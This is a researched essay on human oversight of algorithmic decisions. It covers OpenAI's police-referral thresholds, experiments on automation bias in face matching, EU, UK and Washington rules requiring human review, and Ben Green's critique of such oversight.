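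OpenAI didn't report a Texas teenager who role-played shooting his classmates and uploaded a map of his school and pictures of himself with a gun. Employees know of no violence by him since. The company did report a man who had described to ChatGPT how he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend. A court gave him eight years' probation and banned him from having guns or contacting her, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*. The outcomes in Texas and in Tumbler Ridge, where violence did follow, don't by themselves show whether either decision was reasonable.

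A looser threshold for reporting accounts to the police can identify more future attackers, but it can also refer more people who would not have attacked anyone. In a made-up example, reviewers see 1,000 worrying accounts in a year, and five of the users will attack someone unless the police intervene. A strict rule refers 20 accounts, including two of the five, while a looser rule refers 400, including four.

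| | Strict rule | Looser rule |
|---|---|---|
| Future attackers referred | 2 | 4 |
| Future attackers missed | 3 | 1 |
| Other people referred | 18 | 396 |

Under the looser rule, OpenAI gives police the chance to stop two more attacks but also reports 378 more people who would have harmed nobody. Many people would accept that if police responded by carefully checking their records and perhaps having a conversation, but it would be much harder to accept if armed officers turned up each time. The right threshold therefore depends partly on what the police do with a report, which OpenAI doesn't control.

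Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects more wrongful flags as OpenAI tightens its system, though nobody outside the company knows the real numbers. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he compares these flags to the reports that wrongly implicated parents over bath-time photographs of their children.

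*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI has promised a Community Safety Report in 2027. It would help to know how many referrals the police considered credible and how many led them to someone who posed no danger, because a total count would be of little use in judging whether the threshold for referral is right. To check for missed threats, OpenAI could also give independent specialists a mixture of old cases, including Van Rootselaar's under another name, and ask which they would have reported. The specialists would not be told what happened next.

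## Experiments on whether people catch a machine's mistakes

When a Spanish officer leaves a VioGén score unchanged, researchers usually can't tell whether the score was right. Psychologists avoid this problem by giving people cases with known answers, such as two photographs of different people. They can then count how many of the software's mistakes people catch and how many of its correct answers people reject.

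### Choosing from a list of similar faces

White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested the task that an operator faces after a retrospective search. They used software from Cognitec, which also supplies the British police, to compare photographs from real Australian passport applications with more than a million passport pictures and find the most similar faces. Participants saw an applicant's photograph above eight candidates and had 18 seconds to decide which of the eight, if any, was the same person. In half of the trials, the eight included a picture of the applicant from an earlier application.

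| Group | Participants | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Students and members of the public | 48 | 47.6% |
| Passport officers who check such lists at work | 24 | 48.1% |
| Specialist facial examiners | 7 | 69.1% |

Someone who always answered "not on the list" would have scored 50%, slightly more than the passport officers. The officers did catch some fraudsters, which that person never would have. But people made about as many errors when the right person was missing from the list as when he was on it, and when he was missing, any face they chose was the wrong person's.

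Accuracy was unrelated to how many years someone had worked at the passport office. The examiners did better because they chose the wrong face less often, though they overlooked the right face as often as everyone else. Avoiding wrong choices is the more valuable skill for police work, because a wrong choice can lead to an innocent person's arrest. Natural talent seems to help as much as training. In *Diverse types of expertise in facial recognition*, seven "super-recognisers", people with an exceptional ability to recognise faces, scored 76% on a similar test, against 69% for forensic examiners and 46% for students. With so few specialists, the gap between 76% and 69% could easily be due to chance.

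The software in this experiment is now badly out of date. In a large benchmark test, it put the right person among the top eight candidates about 90% of the time. *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams* (Carragher, Sturman and Hancock, 2024) reports that the best algorithms now exceed 99.9% accuracy on high-quality images. White and colleagues' estimate that human error halved the accuracy of the whole system no longer describes a modern system. The people's results are less likely to have dated, and better software may make their task harder by finding closer lookalikes for them to reject.

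### How a stated answer shifts judgement

The participants choosing from lists did not know which candidate the software ranked highest, whereas an officer who receives a live alert already knows that the system has matched the two faces.

Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, tested how being shown an answer affects people's judgments of faces. They asked 376 volunteers in Maryland to judge 12 difficult pairs of faces. Some volunteers saw only the photographs. Others also saw a label, "same person" or "different people", which the researchers attributed to either a computer or a human. Each pair was labelled "same person" for half of these volunteers and "different people" for the rest, so the labels were right only half the time.

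When the faces belonged to different people, volunteers wrongly judged them to be the same person in 25% of cases if the pair was labelled "same", 17% if it was labelled "different" and 19% if it had no label. Overall accuracy barely changed, because the "same" label also helped people to accept true matches. Howard and colleagues concluded that volunteers could still tell faces apart as well as before, but that the label changed how much resemblance they required, with "same" lowering the requirement.

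The volunteers rejected the false "same" labels three times out of four, so they weren't simply obeying. Labels from a supposed human swayed them as much as labels from the computer, although more of them said they distrusted other people's ability to identify faces. Hearing any answer first may therefore bias people, whoever gives it. If so, a second officer who knows that a colleague has already confirmed a match could be biased in the same way, and their two confirmations would be weaker evidence than two independent judgments.

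Face recognition algorithms influence people's decisions more when the task is harder. Barragan, Howard and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 masks increase the influence of face recognition algorithm decisions*, found that people relied more on the algorithm when the faces wore masks. In Fysh and Bindemann's *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, people matched faces less accurately when the label on the screen was wrong. According to *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, people followed such labels even when told to ignore them, and relied on the software more when they had to hurry.

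Stewart and Kukucka (2025), in *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches*, had 149 people simulate police searches by comparing a perpetrator's face with those of three candidates. In one search, the researchers randomly assigned each candidate a confidence score. In another, they randomly assigned biographical details, some of which suggested guilt. Participants thought the candidate with the high score, or with the incriminating details, looked most like the perpetrator. They also misidentified the candidate with the incriminating details most often.

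This complicates the usual advice to look for other evidence after a match. An officer who reads about a candidate's burglary conviction before comparing the photographs may see a resemblance because of the conviction. The officer will then believe that the face and the record support each other, when the record has influenced how the officer saw the face. Comparing the faces first would avoid this.

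### When the software is usually right

Labels that are wrong half the time don't represent good software well. In *Simulated Automated Facial Recognition Systems as Decision-Aids in Forensic Face Matching Tasks*, Carragher and Hancock (2022) ran five online experiments with aids, most of which were much more accurate. Participants judged 84 pairs of faces alone, then another 84 with the software's answer on the screen. They knew they should overrule the software when they thought it was wrong. The researchers based its answers on a real algorithm, which had made no mistakes on these pairs, and added some errors.

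| Software's answers | Software alone | People alone | People with the software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very accurate | 97.6% | 75.5% | 83.5% |
| Very accurate, with a similarity score | 97.6% | 76.2% | 86.6% |
| Accurate | 92.9% | 76.6% | 84.0% |
| Little better than chance | 54.8% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find easy | 90.5% | 75.3% | 82.9% |
| Wrong only on pairs that people find hard | 90.5% | 76.5% | 83.1% |

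Good software raised people's accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points, but they would have done better by copying all its answers. The very accurate software made two mistakes in 84 pairs, while the people using it made about 14. At least 12 of those must have come from overruling a correct answer, even though the participants knew how accurate the software was.

Participants also missed many of the software's mistakes. When the very accurate software identified two different people as the same person, accuracy on those pairs was 15 points lower than when people judged them without its help. The same person can evidently rely on the software too little and too much within a few minutes.

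Carragher and Hancock expected participants to do better when the software failed only on easy pairs, which at least 89% of people had previously judged correctly without help. Participants should have noticed these errors and outscored the software. Instead, their accuracy on the easy pairs fell when the software got them wrong, and their overall score stayed below the software's. This weakens the common argument that a person will at least catch obvious mistakes.

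More encouragingly, the nearly useless software did no measurable harm, even in a version of the experiment where the researchers hadn't revealed how poor it was. People seem able to tell when a system is bad overall, even though they seem unable to tell which of a good system's answers are wrong.

Some people can accept a machine's correct answers and still catch its mistakes. In a 2024 experiment by Carragher and colleagues, 160 Americans improved from 82.2% accuracy alone to 91.3% with software that was right 95% of the time. Their average remained below the software's score, but a few participants got every pair right by accepting all its correct answers and rejecting both of its errors. People who trusted the software more also gained more from it, as one would expect with an aid this accurate, but that isn't a reason to encourage trust in a less accurate one.

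### When a reviewer makes the result worse

A made-up example shows why it matters how many correct answers a reviewer rejects. Suppose a system raises 1,000 alerts, and a reviewer rejects half of the false ones and a tenth of the true ones. Half is roughly the most false alerts that operators caught in London's early trials of live facial recognition. Officers stop everyone whose alert the reviewer accepts.

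| | 30 alerts are false | 300 alerts are false |
|---|---|---|
| Innocent people stopped without a reviewer | 30 | 300 |
| Innocent people stopped with the reviewer | 15 | 150 |
| Sought people the reviewer lets go | 97 | 70 |
| Wrong decisions with the reviewer | 112 | 220 |

The reviewer halves the number of innocent people stopped, whether 300 or 30 of the alerts are false. With 300 false alerts, total wrong decisions fall from 300 to 220. With 30, they rise from 30 to 112, because the reviewer mistakenly rejects some of the many true alerts. This reviewer reduces the total only if more than one alert in six is false.

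Adding up the mistakes treats them all as equally serious, which they rarely are. With 30 false alerts, the reviewer misses between six and seven sought people for each innocent person spared. At the error rate the Metropolitan Police reports for 2026, about one false alert in 170, the same reviewer would miss about 34 for each innocent person spared. That may be justified if a false match can put someone in jail for months, but it is much harder to justify if the innocent person would only have had a short conversation with an officer.

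Wider research has found similar results. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled more than 300 results from over 100 experiments on many kinds of task. On average, people and AI together performed worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The difference is small, and the comparison is demanding because a combination can do much better than the person alone and still do worse than the machine alone, as happened in Carragher and Hancock's experiments.

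Working together brought gains where people were better than the AI and losses where the AI was better, a difference the average does not show. A likely reason is that people who are good at the task can recognise the AI's mistakes, while weaker ones have to guess which answers to reject. If so, a human check that improved an old system's results may worsen those of its more accurate successor.

This applies when the reviewer looks at the same material as the software. But an officer who checks someone's identification or alibi can correct a very accurate system's mistakes without being good at comparing faces.

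### Combining independent judgements

Combining two judgments of the same photographs can improve accuracy if each is made without knowledge of the other. Phillips, Yates and colleagues (2018), in *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, gave 57 professional facial examiners three months to compare very difficult pairs of face photographs. The examiners rated each pair from −3, strong support for different people, to +3, strong support for the same person. Four algorithms rated the same pairs, and the researchers averaged each examiner's ratings with an algorithm's.

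They measured accuracy by the AUC, the same measure of correct ranking that VioGén's developers used. The median score was 0.68 for students and 0.93 for examiners, and the best algorithm scored 0.96. Examiners combined with that algorithm had a median of 1.0, so at least half of these combinations ranked every pair correctly. The combinations also did better than the average of two examiners.

The order matters because an examiner who sees the algorithm's rating first may be swayed by it, and a mistake by the algorithm then affects both ratings. Suppose the algorithm mistakenly rates photographs of two different people +2. An examiner who works alone notices differently shaped ears and gives −3. The average is −0.5, so the examiner's strong evidence outweighs the algorithm's error. If the examiner instead sees the algorithm's rating first and becomes just one step less certain, giving −2,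 the average is 0, which does not indicate whether the faces match.

Averaging also takes the final decision away from the person. The examiner can't overrule the algorithm on a hunch, as Carragher and Hancock's participants often did, but also can't reject an absurd match. Carragher and Hancock therefore suggest that any such procedure should let people flag the software's glaring errors. Averaging two ratings takes time, so it suits searches of stored photographs better than live monitoring of a crowd by officers in a van.

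The benefit depends on who is paired with the software. Phillips and colleagues found no improvement when they combined examiners with a 2015 algorithm that was only as good as the students. *Unlocking the power of partnership* (2025) found more generally that the further apart a person and a machine were in accuracy, the less they gained from combining their judgements. The examiners in the 2018 study were paired with algorithms close to their own level, and software has improved a great deal since. Averaging an ordinary officer's opinion with the output of a leading algorithm today would probably add little accuracy and might reduce it.

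### Advice that fits what people already believe

Outside face matching, people don't always defer to a machine. In two experiments on public-sector decisions, researchers showed participants a prediction of how well a teacher would perform, along with other evidence that contradicted it. Some participants believed the prediction came from an algorithm, and others believed it came from a human expert. The researchers found no evidence of automation bias in either experiment.

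In one of them, the researchers also varied the teacher's ethnic background. Participants were more likely to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped minority. Whether the advice came from a machine or an expert again made no significant difference, so people seem to have used it as support for what they already believed.

Dutch police officers behaved similarly in a test of a mock predictive policing system. *‘Just like I thought’* reports that they trusted and followed recommendations that agreed with their professional intuition, and that explaining the recommendations made no difference to their trust. An officer like this may well reject bad advice, as a reviewer should, but will also reject good advice that contradicts a prejudice, so fairer software won't necessarily lead to fairer decisions.

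An overall override rate, such as the 5% reported for VioGén, can't reveal this kind of selective use. Officers could produce the same rate by overruling high scores equally often for every group of suspects or by overruling them far more often for some groups than for others. To find out which, authorities would have to break down the overrides by group and by whether officers raised or lowered the risk score.

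### Designs that could improve the check

The best evidence supports using specialists. Facial examiners clearly outperformed ordinary staff on the candidate lists, and it was their judgements that improved on a good algorithm. There aren't enough of them to staff every control room, but employers can test ordinary applicants. Individual scores in the passport experiment ranged from 20% to 85%, and White and colleagues argue that choosing staff with such a test could make the whole system more reliable at little cost.

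There is less direct evidence for asking reviewers to judge before they see the software's answer. Mueller, Hancock and colleagues used this procedure with 110 Londoners in *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches* (2024). Each person judged 160 pairs, first alone and then with the output of software that was right every time. They were more accurate the second time, but nobody got every pair right, even though they knew the software had scored over 99.9% in earlier tests. The experiment had no group that saw the answer first, so it can't show whether judging alone first helped. The best argument for the procedure is still the success of independent judgements in Phillips and colleagues' study.

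The Londoners did benefit from seeing a similarity score instead of a bare "match" or "mismatch". Only a tenth of the pairs were mismatches, which tempts people to answer "match" too readily. Those who saw scores did this less, because a score close to the threshold showed them that the software's answer was uncertain. But Stewart and Kukucka's random scores misled people, so a score helps only if it is accurate. A reviewer who has already recorded an opinion should be better able to resist a misleading score.

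White and colleagues also propose slipping known matches into the daily work of people who check candidate lists. They didn't test this, but an earlier experiment cited by Mueller and colleagues gives a good reason to try it. People in that experiment missed about a quarter of mismatched faces when half of all pairs were mismatches, and nearly half when only a tenth were. As the software improves, its errors become rarer and reviewers become more likely to overlook them. Besides testing reviewers, planted cases might keep them alert by making errors less unusual. Like the errors planted in AI-written police reports, these cases would have to be plausible, and the system would have to identify them as planted before any officer started looking for a suspect who didn't exist.

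### How far the results apply to real work

Most participants in these experiments were volunteers who earned a few pounds and knew that their mistakes wouldn't send anyone to jail. Professionals may take more care. The passport officers' results suggest that care alone doesn't make someone good at comparing faces, though the officers were also taking a test.

Results from face matching also don't apply directly to content moderation. There is a correct answer to whether two photographs show the same person, but experienced moderators may disagree about whether a joke is a threat. When they do, researchers have no agreed answer for judging whether the software or the moderator made a mistake.

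For police work, the biggest gap in the face experiments is that participants usually had only photographs and couldn't ask for a name or call an employer. The experiments therefore measure how well people compare faces, but several wrongful arrests happened because officers didn't use stronger evidence that was available to them. Trials with working officers are possible, as the randomised test of report-writing software in New Hampshire showed. A useful trial would give investigators a convincing face match and an equally convincing alibi, and record how many checked the alibi before asking for an arrest.

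## Laws that require a person to take part

Lawmakers have relied on human review without waiting for trials of that kind. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) collects 41 laws, guidelines and other documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, fourteen emphasize that officials keep their discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. EU law first restricted fully automated decisions, and its newer rules give more detail on what the overseer needs.

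### Decisions based "solely" on software

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. An organisation may automate such a decision if the person explicitly consents, a contract makes it necessary, or legislation authorises it. An organisation that relies on consent or a contract must at least let the person state their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

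The rule's scope depends almost entirely on the word "solely". Read literally, the rule doesn't cover a decision that a clerk approves without looking, so organisations have a reason to add a superficial check. European regulators tried to prevent this in guidance from 2018, which Green quotes as requiring oversight to be more than "a token gesture". That is a sensible reading, but to enforce it, a regulator has to find out what the clerk does when reviewing decisions.

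When police investigate crime, the EU's Law Enforcement Directive applies instead of the GDPR. Article 11 of the directive requires member states to prohibit solely automated decisions that have an adverse legal effect on someone or significantly affect them, unless legislation authorises the decision and provides safeguards, including a right to human intervention. Consent is not an exception, presumably because a suspect can hardly refuse freely.

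An arrest has an adverse legal effect, but an officer makes it, even if a face match was the only reason. Article 11 therefore restricts little of what European police do with such software, unless a court treats the officer's part as a formality.

### When the score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a loan applicant a poor score, and a lender turned the applicant down. The applicant asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the details as trade secrets, and argued that the lender, not SCHUFA, had made the decision.

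The EU's Court of Justice rejected that argument on 7 December 2023. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant had a poor score. The judges also found that applicants would be less protected if only the lender were treated as making a decision. SCHUFA would then owe them no explanation under the rules on automated decisions, and the lender couldn't explain a calculation it had never seen.

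After SCHUFA, a decision can count as automated even if a person signs it. The judgment interprets the GDPR, not the police directive, but the two are worded similarly enough that a court could well reason the same way about a police score. The result would vary by system. London officers take no action on more than a third of their live face recognition alerts, so it would be hard to show that the alert decides what happens to people. The case of the Spanish judge who cited a low VioGén score when refusing to stop a father's visits is closer to SCHUFA, because one authority produced the score and another relied on it, but a police officer had filled in the form and could have raised the result.

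The court didn't say how much reliance counts as strong. Some official guidance treats it as a warning sign when staff frequently agree with the software. Green thinks this is a mistake, because an agency should improve or stop using an algorithm that needs frequent correction. Counting disagreements also gives organisations a reason to have staff overrule good advice, so that the process looks less automated.

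### What the overseer needs under the AI Act

The GDPR says little about what a person needs in order to oversee software well. The EU's AI Act is more specific about systems it classes as high-risk, which include remote face recognition and several kinds of police software. The European Commission's *Article 14* gives the current text of the main rule. Developers must design these systems so that the people assigned to oversee them can, as far as is appropriate:

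- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse it
- stop the system safely.

The European Commission's *Article 26* also requires the organisation that uses the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The Polish job centre advisers whose managers forbade them to overrule an algorithm would not have had that authority.

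These requirements concern the conditions for good oversight, which are separate from whether the overseer catches mistakes. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) says that defining when oversight is effective, or when overseers recognise automation bias, remains a challenge. Awareness of the bias may not be enough, since people in a face-matching experiment still followed the software's wrong labels after being told to ignore its labels.

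Article 14 has an extra rule for remote biometric identification, which includes live face recognition and searches of CCTV stills. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it. The Act's preamble, as reproduced by DATUREX, a German data protection consultancy, adds that one of the two can be the system's operator and that an automatic log of their checks may be enough.

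However, EU or national law can exempt law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum from the two-person rule on the grounds that it is disproportionate. In these areas, a false match can lead to someone being detained, and the case for an exemption seems weak. In London and Western Australia, an operator and an officer on the street already look at each alert before anyone is arrested, even with a crowd walking past, and a search of stored photographs is rarely so urgent. The requirement that the two people check a match separately could matter more than how many people check it, but a log of two confirmations wouldn't show whether the second officer already knew the first one's answer.

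### Who must approve a face search

The AI Act also requires a human decision before live biometric identification begins. Article 5 prohibits police from using it in public places except to search for missing people and victims of certain crimes, such as trafficking; to prevent a specific threat to life or a terrorist attack; or to look for suspects in listed serious crimes that carry a maximum sentence of at least four years.

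*Article 5*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires a court or an independent authority to authorise each use in advance, after the police have assessed its effect on fundamental rights. In an emergency, the police can start at once and apply for authorisation within 24 hours. If it is refused, they must stop and delete the data, according to a passage of the preamble that the firm also reproduces.

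London's facial recognition deployments would not easily fit these rules. The Metropolitan Police authorises them itself, and its watchlist includes people who are on it only because a court has restricted what they may do. Unlike better checks of the alerts, prior authorisation by a judge also addresses the objection to scanning the crowd at all, because the judge can refuse to allow it.

For retrospective searches, Article 26 requires police to get authorisation beforehand or within 48 hours when they are looking for someone already suspected or convicted of a crime. They don't need it for the "initial identification of a potential suspect" based on verifiable facts directly linked to the offence. The searches that led to the arrests of Robert Williams in Detroit and Alvi Choudhury in Southampton would probably have fallen under this exception, since the police had footage of a crime and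 were trying to identify the person in it. So police would not need authorisation for the kind of search that led to most of the known wrongful arrests.

Other parts of Article 26 would have helped more. Police must record every search in the case file, so a detective should not be left with only a note that somebody "was recognized", as happened in Kimberlee Williams's case. They also may not make a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a match. But "solely" leaves a gap, as it does in the GDPR, because a detective could still cite a line-up that followed directly from the match as further evidence. The Detroit settlement's rule on line-ups therefore protects suspects better.

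### What applies now

Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them a few days beforehand because the technical standards and national supervisory bodies weren't ready.

| Rule in the AI Act | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Limits on live biometric identification by police, and the ban on some crime prediction | 2 February 2025 |
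| Design for human oversight, two-person confirmation, trained overseers, rules on retrospective searches | 2 December 2027 |
| The same duties for public authorities' older systems, if their design hasn't changed significantly | 2 August 2030 |

The third row may cover more than software that police forces already own. The grace period depends on when the first unit of a model came onto the market, so a force could apparently buy an unchanged older model in 2028 and still have until August 2030 to comply.

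The regulation also weakened a duty already in force, which required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI understood it sufficiently. Organisations must now only "support the development" of that understanding, and needn't guarantee any particular level. The stricter requirement for competent overseers of high-risk systems remains, but it doesn't apply until December 2027. A European police force that searches stored photographs today must therefore rely mainly on data protection law and its own national rules for guidance on the human check.

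### Britain's "meaningful human involvement"

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but has since rewritten the part about automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. This puts into statute what European regulators had said only in guidance, and the rules now cover decisions that a clerk approves without reading.

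Under the Act, anyone judging whether a person's involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. The Act doesn't specify how much time, information or authority the person needs for their involvement to count. Ministers can make regulations that declare particular kinds of involvement meaningful or not. They could use this power to give police forces clear instructions, or to approve a check that achieves very little.

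The bigger change for the police is that they can now generally take a significant decision by software alone, provided they tell the person about it and let them make representations, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. Previously, they could do so only if the law required or authorised it. By default, they still cannot automate significant decisions that use sensitive data, unless the person explicitly consents or there is a basis in law. Sensitive data includes biometric data that identifies someone, so the change affects automated risk scores and the sorting of cases more than face recognition.

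Police can withhold even those safeguards if, for example, telling a suspect would prejudice an investigation. They must then reconsider the decision as soon as is reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. A suspected drug dealer who isn't told that software flagged him can't point out a mistake, so his only protection is the quality of a reconsideration he may never hear about.

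### Washington's definition

A 2020 law in the US state of Washington covers the use of face recognition by state and local agencies. When an agency uses the technology for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including in criminal justice, those decisions must be "subject to meaningful human review". Unlike the British Act, the law defines the phrase, requiring reviewers whose training covers the software's limitations and who have the authority to change the decision.

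A reviewer can meet that definition just by looking at the same two photographs again. Washington partly makes up for this with other rules. A match can't be the only basis for probable cause, police must tell defendants before trial that they used the software, and live identification generally needs a warrant or an emergency. An agency must also test the software under operational conditions before using it for significant decisions, and publish a report on its plans after inviting public comments.

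The rule on probable cause might not have prevented Jalil Richardson's arrest, because prosecutors cited two eyewitnesses as well as the match. But the duty to tell defendants about the software would at least let a defence lawyer ask how the police chose the photographs they showed witnesses.

### Ben Green's argument against relying on oversight

Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan, thinks that laws of this kind can do harm even when agencies obey them. The argument has five steps:

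1. Governments recognise that an algorithm may be inaccurate, biased or too rigid to make a decision alone.
2. They allow it anyway, on condition that a person oversees it.
3. People mostly can't do what this condition assumes, because they are bad at telling which of an algorithm's answers are wrong.
4. The algorithm's faults therefore remain, but the promise of oversight makes it look safe enough to adopt.
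5. When it harms someone, the agency and the manufacturer can blame the employee who should have noticed.

The third step is the most important. Green cites experiments like those on face matching, as well as studies of American judges, who are free to depart from a risk score. The judges often detained people who would have been released based on their scores, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. The usual remedies do not seem to solve the problem. Explanations can make people trust wrong advice more, and training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

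This evidence is mixed. A judge may detain someone for a reason that the score leaves out, so a departure from the score isn't necessarily a mistake, although treating people with the same score differently is hard to defend. Green also mentions a study of a child protection hotline in Pennsylvania, where staff had the caller's allegation as well as the score and were able to override many of the algorithm's errors. The third step is most convincing when reviewers have only the information the software had, as when they compare two photographs.

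Green illustrates the fourth step with *State v. Loomis* (2016), in which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin let sentencing judges consider COMPAS, a commercial score for the risk of reoffending. The court worried about errors and bias, so it required a written warning with each score and stressed that judges must use their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green calls this circular, because there is no point in using a score to improve sentencing if it may never change a sentence.

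That objection oversimplifies slightly, because a score that made no difference to one defendant may properly make a difference to another. Green's more basic complaint, that the court responded to its doubts about the score's quality by adding a warning, is harder to answer. The Michigan State Police report carried a similar warning, which Detroit officers disregarded before they arrested Robert Williams.

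The same arrest illustrates the fifth step. Representatives of the companies behind the face recognition system blamed the way police had used it. Detroit's police chief blamed "sloppy, sloppy investigative work" and said facial recognition hadn't failed. The department disciplined the detective and a commanding officer. But the chief had also admitted that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green holds the people who chose to use the system more responsible than those who operated it. Although the discipline wasn't unfair, it didn't change the department's rules.

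### Proving that the check works

Green proposes an alternative called institutional oversight, which would make the agency justify its plans before it uses an algorithm for an important decision. The proposal doesn't call for removing the person.

The agency would first have to show that the decision should involve an algorithm at all. Green would ban some uses outright, including face recognition by the police. For other uses, the answer would depend on how much individual judgement the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. The agency could largely automate a decision if the software is reliable and the rule is simple, as is roughly the case for detecting a phone in a driver's hand. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of judgement and the algorithm is poor. They should also do so in mixed cases, unless research shows that the software helps them.

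If a person is to oversee the algorithm, the agency must then show that the oversight works. Researchers would test it first on ordinary volunteers, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then on the officials who would do the job. After the launch, the agency would keep monitoring the officials, for instance by checking whether they override results more often for one racial group than another. The agency would publish its evidence and need approval from the public or an elected body before using the system. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already requires its city council's approval for surveillance technology.

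None of the policies Green surveyed required a test of how well people and the algorithm worked together before an agency adopted it. Washington's law requires agencies to test the software itself and consult the public, but they don't have to show that reviewers catch false matches, and no elected body has to approve the plan.

The proposal has drawbacks. A small police force can't run experiments, so a national body would have to do it for everyone, and useful software would arrive later. Voters may also approve a system that mostly burdens a minority. But the test can be simple. Before a force bought a live face recognition system, its operators could judge a few hundred recorded alerts with known answers, and the force could publish the results.

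### Twelve mistaken assumptions

The EDPS, the EU's own privacy regulator, shares much of Green's diagnosis but concentrates on how to make oversight work. Its 2025 paper lists twelve assumptions that it considers mistaken:

- **About the technology:** it will operate only in the conditions its makers expected, and it will hand unusual cases to a person.
- **About people working with it:** automation doesn't influence their judgement; a process with a human supervisor isn't automated; the supervisor has the authority to overrule the system; the supervisor has the practical means to do so; people and machines do better together; explanations improve oversight; and oversight can make up for a faulty system.
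- **About the people themselves:** they know what to do, they are able to do it, and they have the right intentions.

The EDPS illustrates each one with a failure, such as the Basque police officers and judges who reportedly lacked the training to interpret a risk score for severe partner violence. It chose these cases to make a point, so they don't show how often oversight fails, but they help show which failures the law has addressed. The AI Act covers authority, training and the means to intervene, at least on paper, but contains much less about intentions.

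Australia's Robodebt scheme shows why reviewers' intentions matter. Between 2016 and 2019, software compared welfare recipients' reported income with tax data and generated debt notices. Staff were formally responsible for reviewing the notices and, according to the EDPS, could in theory have stopped the wrong ones, but performance targets rewarded them for issuing more. In an experiment by the European Commission's research centre, 1,400 professionals in recruitment and lending were no more likely to follow a system designed to be fair than a biased one, and they tended to put their company's interests before fairness. More training in how the software works would not have changed the goals of either group.

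### The case for keeping a person

People who defend these laws can accept most of this evidence and still want a human decision-maker, because accuracy isn't the only reason to have one. An officer who signs an arrest report can be questioned in court about why the match seemed convincing and what else the officer checked. Software can't be questioned this way, and the company that made it may refuse to explain how it works by claiming trade secrecy, as SCHUFA did. Green's worry about scapegoats is a good reason to hold police chiefs and manufacturers responsible in addition to the officer.

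Another argument is that dignity requires letting someone who faces a serious penalty explain themselves to a person who can understand the explanation and act on it. Green accepts that decisions involving ethics and context need human judgement, and cites research in which people found evaluation by an algorithm dehumanising. The dignity argument is weaker for a parking fine than for a prison sentence. It is also weak if the reviewer spends five seconds on the case, because an official who never reads the explanation treats the person no better than software would.

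An appeal has a more practical benefit, because it brings in facts the machine never had. The Queensland drivers with medical exemptions from wearing a seatbelt needed someone who could read a doctor's letter, however accurate the camera was. Green objects that an appeal comes after the harm and puts the burden on the victim, who may not have the time or knowledge to complain. That is a reason to check serious cases before the decision takes effect, but appeals can still help those who do complain.

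A flawed human check may still be better than none. Reviewers in Queensland rejected the great majority of the camera system's suspected offences, and even the London operators in the early trials may have stopped some false matches. If a government is going to use the software anyway, removing the human check would expose more innocent drivers and passers-by to its mistakes. Green replies that the government might not have adopted the software without the promise of that check. These claims can both be true of the same system, so it makes sense to ask for proof that the check works before a force buys the software, and to keep an imperfect reviewer once it is running.
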